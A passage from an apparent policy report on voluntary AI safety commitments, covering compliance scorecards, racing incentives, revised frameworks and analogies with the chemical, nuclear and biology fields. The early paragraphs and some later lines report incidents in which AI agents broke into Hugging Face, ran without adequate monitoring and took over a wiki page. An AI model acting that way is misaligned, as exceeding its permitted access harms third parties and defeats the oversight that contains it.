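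Defenders of voluntary practice can argue that outsiders know about most of these failures because companies and AISI chose to publish them. This argument is strongest for Anthropic, whose staff found the January incident in the company's own records seven months later, after a rival's disclosure prompted them to look. OpenAI also published embarrassing details it might have kept private, including the decision not to stop the June test. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to a model used only inside a company.

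OpenAI deserves less credit for admitting its involvement because the connection would probably have emerged anyway. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. Journalists made the employees' emails public. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed even after the August report.

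Voluntary disclosure also gives companies influence over their investigators. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. State prosecutors can investigate without a company's invitation. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach, Sabin reports, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents.

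Yet commercial pressure cannot explain everything that went wrong. AISI, a government body with no model to sell, also ran powerful agents without adequate monitoring. Moving dangerous tests from companies to public institutions would remove the pressure of a launch date, but the institutions would still need better sandboxes and people watching them.

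## Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

In 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised the US government that they would test their models for dangerous behaviour. All three disclosed break-ins by their own models in 2026. Researchers have tried to measure how well companies keep promises like these.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments negotiated by the White House. The first was to carry out "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security (White House, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The companies were to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools and physical machinery, models copying themselves, and bias. They also promised to draw on independent experts for every major release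 the commitments covered.

The other seven commitments were to share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on new models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model already released. A company could therefore release a weaker model without any testing and not break its promises. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to each company's own best model. No version specified who would enforce the promises. The Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) noted that the July text called for some outside oversight but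 didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The second set of promises came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below it. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below that level.

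| | First signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| White House | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple |
| Seoul | May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |

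The Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either published a framework by a given date or did not. But the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies withhold some sensitive commercial information and change their approach if they publish their reasons.

### Turning the White House promises into scores

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

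The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts and product policies. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if the researchers found inadequate evidence or none. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

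Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The paper gives a reason for every score, so readers can check the judgements.

The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

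| Commitment | Average | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies without such models got full marks by default |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five gave results of adversarial tests |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
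| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Red teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House list |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
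| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | No company that develops frontier models got full marks |

The default marks inflate the top score, but the eight companies that do make audio or image models still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

The paper reports two different average scores for protecting model weights. The difference matches the effect of one scoring decision about Palantir, a software company that does not develop frontier models. The average is 23% if Palantir gets full marks by default and 17% if it gets zero. Full marks also raise Palantir's overall score from 37% to 47%.

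Low scores for security are also hard to interpret, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three security indicators. Others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

### External red teaming at Cohere and IBM

The indicator for external red teaming is based on the promise to involve independent experts in testing major releases. To score the point, a company had to describe a structured exercise devoted to external red teaming, including what the outside testers did. A standing bug bounty did not count.

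The researchers gave the point to Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, because it had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event. In their explanation, they do not link the event to Command R+, the flagship model they used to assess Cohere.

IBM hired another company to red-team its Granite models, which seems closer to what the White House asked for. But IBM did not explain how the testers worked, so it scored 0. It also got no points for internal red teaming or for covering the listed risks, which left it with 0% for red teaming overall. Yet under public reporting, IBM got a point for publishing red-teaming results, while Google, Meta and Amazon did not get that point.

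Both decisions follow from the rules, but they do not show that Cohere's model had better outside testing than IBM's. Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI also passed only because they took part in the public challenge. Eight companies passed this indicator, so half of the passes depend on one event.

### Who published a safety framework

By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks among the 20 Seoul signatories. Its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing procedures, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework for severe risks.

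The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test soon after the deadline and concluded that most of the original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. METR later listed Meta and xAI as having published frameworks. The two results are compatible because METR records whether a framework exists, while the Midas Project asked whether each company had done everything it promised.

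A third approach is to grade the contents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria each and gives reasons for every score. Unlike a list of publications, these scores can distinguish a detailed policy from a short statement of good intentions, but they still cover only what companies say they will do.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

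The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more recent scorecard. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Five of the companies also answered its 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, judging for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades.

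| Company | White House promises met, end of 2024 | Seoul framework published, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | C |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | 77% | Yes | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Did not sign | No | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

Alibaba Cloud, which received a D−, and DeepSeek, which failed, signed neither set of promises.

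The same three companies lead both scorecards, but their grades are much worse than their percentages. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for taking a minimum acceptable step towards keeping a promise. The institute's experts graded companies against absolute safety standards, and a company can keep many of its promises while falling well short of those standards.

xAI's results show how little publication alone can mean. It had published a framework, as it promised in Seoul, but the institute found no procedure connecting the framework's danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models. xAI got a D for its framework. Z.ai had published no framework and got a D−, which the institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership on safety.

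The index also includes indicators for things no company had promised, such as answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Outsiders can check Wang and colleagues' results point by point, but they cannot see how far the index's experts disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

OpenAI led the index's risk-assessment area because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. The index came out in the same month as the Hugging Face breach but relied on older evidence, and none of its six risk-assessment indicators directly measured whether a company could contain its own tests.

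### Promises that change after companies make them

Anthropic has retreated from a pledge to pause, and the institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted these retreats as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

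Whether these companies broke a promise depends partly on which text they are judged against. A company that rewrites its policy and follows the new version complies with its current policy but not with the original. The Seoul text permits changes that companies explain publicly, but companies also promise in it not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold. A company that went ahead with such a model because its rivals had done so would break that promise, unless it had also raised the threshold.

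The institute can detect this kind of retreat because it keeps most of its indicators the same from one edition to the next. A scorecard that covered only current policies would miss it.

### System cards as evidence

Much of the evidence behind these scores comes from system cards and similar reports. The White House commitments required a report for each significant new model they covered. Each report had to include the safety evaluations, any limitations that affect how people should use the model, the model's effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

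A report can include all of this and still be impossible to check. Suppose the homework tutor's system card states that "external experts red-teamed the product". A school learns almost nothing from this. A more useful card would state that six teachers made 900 attempts to obtain exam answers from the version now on sale, that 11 succeeded, as judged by a published rubric, and that two of those still worked after fixes. Another team could repeat that test. The card should also name anyone who paid the testers.

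Many of the reports that Wang and colleagues examined gave much less detail. Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple described red teaming of their flagship models but did not give the results. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations but no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The researchers found no published safety evaluations from Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce or Stability AI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the points for both safety evaluations and adversarial test results.

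Some thin descriptions still earned credit. Cohere got the point for reporting limitations because it listed the languages its model supports. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model discussed several safety problems, but OpenAI did not get the point because the researchers wanted a comprehensive account of the model's limitations. A reader concerned about safety would probably learn more from OpenAI's card.

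Companies sometimes defend their record by interpreting a promise loosely. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting but not as sharing, which they took to mean passing on information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not say whether the rewards covered its AI systems. The researchers were more positive about a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they did not treat it as proof of compliance.

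Readers also need to know how a developer intended its model to behave, because otherwise they cannot tell whether an odd result in a system card is a fault or a design choice. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published detailed specifications of intended behaviour. Meta has promised to publish one.

### Disclosure, practice and change

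All these methods depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a company that protects its model weights extremely well but publishes nothing about it would score 0, while a company that publishes an access policy its engineers ignore could score 1. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

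A point for one good action can also hide other conduct that undermines that action. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although they note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of such abuse.

Surveys can reveal weaknesses that companies do not publicize. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. But companies can decline to answer, as xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did in 2026.

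Promises to give something to an outside body are easier to verify because the recipient knows whether it arrived. At a summit in Britain in 2023, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI safety institute test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided access.

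It is even harder to show that a promise changed what a company did. White House officials admitted in 2023 that some companies were already doing some of what they had promised, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Most already ran internal red-teaming exercises. The new element was a promise from all of them to let outside experts test their systems before release.

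Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed, or compare them with similar companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fit the commitments better.

To estimate the effect of a promise, researchers would need to compare a company before and after it signed, and compare its progress with that of a similar company that never signed. Suppose the signatory met 15 indicators before signing and 20 afterwards, while the other company went from 10 to 14 over the same period. The signatory gained five indicators but might have gained four of them without signing, so the best estimate of the promise's effect would be one indicator. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making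 it and explain what they did differently because of it.

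## How competition weakens voluntary practice, and what holds it up

A company that spends three months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that spends three weeks. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this pressure can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would like. The paper gives OpenAI as the affiliation of all three.

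The argument starts with the usual reasons companies make products safe: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. All three work less well for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, many of the people it harms never bought it, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. If being first is also valuable, a company that cuts its testing gains on its rivals and gives them a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in roughly their old positions, but with riskier products. This is a collective action problem: all the companies would be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating.

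The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, which may not exist. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better because they can learn from the leader's research, and they present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios. Drug companies also profit from speed, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces have made it expensive to sell unsafe drugs.

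### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B both sell homework tutors to schools. Each must decide whether to complete a full review or cut it short to launch sooner. The payoffs below are invented and include everything each company values. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B reviews fully | B cuts its review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts its review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

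If B reviews fully, A gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by cutting back. If B cuts back, A gets 1 by reviewing fully and 2 by cutting back. A gains one point by cutting back whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut back and get 2 points each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had reviewed fully.

Trust alone cannot solve this. Suppose A believes B will review fully with probability *p*. A expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from reviewing and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from cutting. Cutting is better by one point for any *p*, even if A is certain that B will review fully.

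Suppose someone discovers a cut review with probability *q*, and the company then faces a penalty *F*. A company that cuts its review earns, on average, 4 − *qF* against a careful rival and 2 − *qF* against a careless one. In both cases, a full review is the better choice once *qF* is greater than 1. If outsiders discover half of all cut reviews, a penalty just above 2 is enough. If they discover one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, more than three times what a company earns when both do full reviews. Scorecards based on what companies publish are unlikely to raise *q* much.

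Customers can also penalize a company for cutting its review, but only if they can buy from a more careful rival. Suppose the company loses 1.5 points in sales if its rival reviews fully and nothing if both cut, ignoring any sales the careful company gains. A now gets 2.5 instead of 4 by cutting against a careful rival. If *p* is the chance that B reviews fully, A expects 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p* from cutting and 1 + 2*p* from a full review. A full review is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. Trust matters in this version because B can change A's decision by proving that it reviews its products.

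Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that favour cooperation:

- high confidence that others will cooperate
- large gains when everyone does
- small losses for a company whose rivals do not
- small gains from exploiting a careful rival
- large losses when nobody cooperates.

Repeated releases also help sustain reviews. Suppose B reviews fully until A cuts a review, then cuts its own reviews forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight A gives to each release relative to the one before it. Reviewing every time is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A. Cutting is worth 4 now and 2 in every later release, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Reviewing is at least as good for A if δ is 0.5 or more. This works only if B notices the cut and A cares enough about later releases, which it may not if it believes its next model could give it a lasting lead.

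Real companies choose how much to review, rather than whether to review at all. They may also underinvest without realising it, or disagree about whether a rival has kept its word. The game explains why companies that care about safety might still cut back on it, but not how often they do.

### What companies changed in their promises

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version dropped the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had no operational role. It allows the company to release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The new rule is not obviously weaker, because dangerous models still need safeguards.

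OpenAI's new clause about rivals responds more directly to competition. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. Before adjusting, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

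The conditions would stop OpenAI from matching or undercutting a careless rival, but its standards would still depend on that rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on a ten-point scale and the rival's scored 3, OpenAI could in principle drop to 4, provided it judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The decision would depend mostly on that judgement, which OpenAI would be making under commercial pressure.

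Anthropic made a larger change to its policy. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In the policy in force since July 2026, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

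Besides its promise to delay when it has a clear lead, Anthropic now makes two commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own models until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

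None of this requires a delay in a close race if even one competitor cannot show that its model is safe. The pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest in such a race. Anthropic has also added public safety goals and will grade itself against them, but it does not call them hard commitments.

Anthropic reasonably argues that a lone pause may achieve little if others carry on. But the company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before competition had tested it. It could also have made the promise conditional in 2023. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Withdrawing the pledge may also have made the collective action problem slightly worse, because rivals now have less reason to believe the next one.

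Companies also appear to have cut testing time. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The *Financial Times* had reported that testers who once had months now sometimes had days. OpenAI says in the framework that more frequent releases require automated tests that can keep pace, along with occasional deeper checks. Faster tests are not necessarily worse, but there is stronger evidence that competition affected safety. In 2026, OpenAI insisted that tests move quickly enough to meet release dates, despite employees' warnings.

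After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI slowed down and added monitoring without any promise that competitors would do the same, which is some evidence that voluntary practice can survive competition. The slowdown included two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. But it took these steps after an accident, when the consequences of another failure had become much easier to imagine.

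OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, took staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, but it expresses doubt that every frontier developer will easily accept a common plan.

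### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

The chemical industry tried self-regulation after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the late 1980s the main American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. In the early years they assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for companies that fell short.

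King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join. After the programme began, members cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. This gives no support to the idea that the programme worked, though it does not prove that membership made companies worse, because members may have differed in other ways.

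Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for the fact that companies had chosen whether to join, and estimated that plants owned by participating companies emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In a separate study, however, they estimated that the programme had reduced the likelihood of industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The same difference probably applies to AI, where concern for reputation does little to prevent slow harms.

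American nuclear operators built a stronger system. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. It rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, so executives whose plants rate poorly have to face peers who know about it.

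Insurance adds a financial penalty, because the insurer that the operators jointly own considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. American law also requires all operators to contribute if damage from one reactor exceeds its own insurance, so each company has a direct reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

INPO also has a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine an operator or close its plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the commission had made the failure expensive. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and senior executives soon left.

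Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, and suggest that the regulator may explain the difference. But comparing only two industries cannot separate the regulator's effect from the effects of insurance, expert inspectors or the memory of an accident.

The nuclear industry also offers evidence that competition does not always weaken safety. After several states opened their electricity markets, regulated utilities sold many reactors to companies that competed for profit. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the safety records of these reactors before and after the sales with those of reactors that had not been sold. Safety did not get worse, and on some measures it improved. Profit-seeking owners may take good care of a reactor because a shutdown costs them so much. However, they still had to satisfy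 INPO, their insurer and the commission.

AI companies would find it difficult to copy INPO. Nuclear operators mostly sell the same product in different places, so one company loses little by showing another how it runs a plant. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. The United States also has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI, although there are plans for a standards authority.

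### Support for good practice without a law

Large customers can do some of a regulator's work. A school district buying 100,000 subscriptions can require the tutor company to publish its test results as a condition of the contract, which a single family cannot do. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, describes how large drug companies pressed their DNA suppliers to screen orders. Big firms that sell to the public have more to lose from a scandal, so they have a reason to demand higher standards from their suppliers.

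Loke examined six past cases in which scientists or companies had coordinated to reduce the risks of a technology. Self-governance seemed more likely when the danger was easy to see, the field was small, respected scientists supported it, and the government looked ready to step in. In 1939 and 1940, for example, the physicist Leo Szilard, who could contact many of the leading scientists personally, persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear research that might help Germany. Loke found the cases through short, subjective reviews and warns against generalising from so few. Still, the findings suggest that voluntary practice often depends on the threat of law.

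Insurers benefit when clients are careful, and could charge less to cover products that have passed an outside test. But they need records of past losses to set prices, and few exist for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Refusing coverage may frighten developers, but it doesn't offer them lower premiums for reducing the risk.

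Skilled staff can leave for a competitor. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, publicly criticized the company's priorities, and then joined Anthropic. Employees can also tell outsiders what they know. In its policy, Anthropic promises to show each full risk report to at least 200 employees and bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns. These measures make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise. But staff who own shares in their employer, or who think a rival would be worse, may keep quiet.

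Reputation restrains companies only if people learn about their failures, so a company that hides an incident avoids the penalty unless someone else discovers it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

One company's accident can also hurt its competitors, since the public and politicians may blame the whole industry. This gives companies a reason to help each other with safety. But the incentive is weaker than it may seem, because a company deciding whether to cut a review will consider the damage an accident would do to itself but not to its rivals. Nuclear operators solved part of this problem by inspecting each other. The closest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum.

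Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's framework lists the forum among the outside bodies whose feedback the company may use when deciding which dangers to track. This cooperation can keep companies from repeating each other's mistakes. But the forum does not inspect its members' laboratories or publish ratings of them, and it has no regulator to turn to when a member ignores its advice. In these respects it is closer to the early Responsible Care programme than to INPO.

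In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards, and both published their results in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests designed to provoke false statements, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or o3 to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons.

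The exercise gave each company results it had not chosen and could not suppress, and showed that rivals could test each other without waiting for a law. However, the models were already on sale, so the findings could not delay a launch, and neither company could require the other to fix anything. A company's tests may also suit its own models better, since its engineers know how to get the best from them.

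Competition strained the companies' relations that August, when Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. The companies could evidently preserve a narrow agreement about safety despite the strain, but nothing obliged them to continue it.

### Companies outside the agreements

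Every voluntary agreement leaves some companies out. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, for example, signed neither set of promises, and both publish models whose weights anyone can download. While members spend time on reviews, an outsider can attract customers who want a cheaper or less restricted product.

Open-weight models are a particular problem because users can run them without the developer's filters and retrain them to answer requests they once refused. A dangerous open model therefore strengthens the argument that a closed model of similar ability adds little risk. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's revised policy both reflect this concern.

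But developers can easily use this concern as an excuse. An open model that matches last year's closed models does not justify weaker safeguards on this year's closed models. Many harms also depend on the product rather than on what is available elsewhere. If the homework tutor encourages a pupil to stop eating, the availability of worse chatbots does not excuse it. Open weights also benefit safety, because outside researchers can study a model without its developer's permission.

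A single secretive or careless company is enough to suspend Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' protections, which shows how much influence an outsider can have. A promise that applied to each competitor separately would be harder for one outsider to undo, but would place a heavier burden on Anthropic.

### Shared standards and smaller rivals

Agreements that include everyone can also burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a common standard requires a review that costs $2 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02% of its revenue on the review, while a start-up with revenue of $4 million would spend half. The start-up might give up, sell itself to the larger company, or build its product on the larger company's model.

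In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes critics who argue that such proposals are partly designed to protect established companies from smaller rivals.

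The objection that safety rules favor large companies over smaller competitors is strongest against rules that require every developer to do the same expensive work. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the most capable models, which small companies rarely build. Anthropic's policy says that decisions about who must provide safety analyses should avoid burdening smaller developers unnecessarily. A rule can make people safer even if a company supports it for commercial gain, but that motive is a reason not to let the largest companies write the rule alone.

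Antitrust law also limits cooperation. It exists partly to stop competitors from making agreements that harm customers, such as fixing prices. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can agree not to compete by cutting safety while still competing to build better products. An agreement to share information about attacks fits this description fairly well. An agreement to slow the release of new models is harder to defend, because customers pay for those models and slower progress may also protect the companies' profits.

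Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow development. The plaintiffs claim that the alleged agreement could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). If the companies did no more than publicly call for slower development, the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The risk of such a lawsuit could still discourage companies from discussing safety.

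Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A narrow exemption is easier to justify than a general one, since companies can warn each other about an attack without discussing prices or launch dates. Coordinated slowdowns would probably need a public body to set the terms and check that companies were not only protecting themselves from competition. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures that change developers' incentives and help monitor them.

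## Self-regulation by biologists: from Asilomar to gene editing

Biologists agreed on a pause in 1974, soon after they had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different species. The pause relied on voluntary restraint, but the rules that replaced it were conditions of public funding. Even so, many people remember what followed that agreement, especially the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, as the best example of experts regulating themselves.

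### The call for a pause

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells cancerous in the laboratory. Microbiologists urged Berg to call off the experiment, which he did in early 1972 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). By 1973 new enzymes had made the technique much easier. Scientists at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy asked Berg for help.

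In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The group disagreed about the much broader practice of putting animal DNA into bacteria, and asked only that scientists consider it carefully. It also proposed an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee. The group conceded that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

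The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and reports that scientists universally observed it. No breach came to light, but nobody enforced the pause, so some breaches may have gone undetected. Suppliers helped spread the word, and one company shipped its enzymes with a printed notice that buyers should not use them for the deferred experiments.

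### Matching containment to risk

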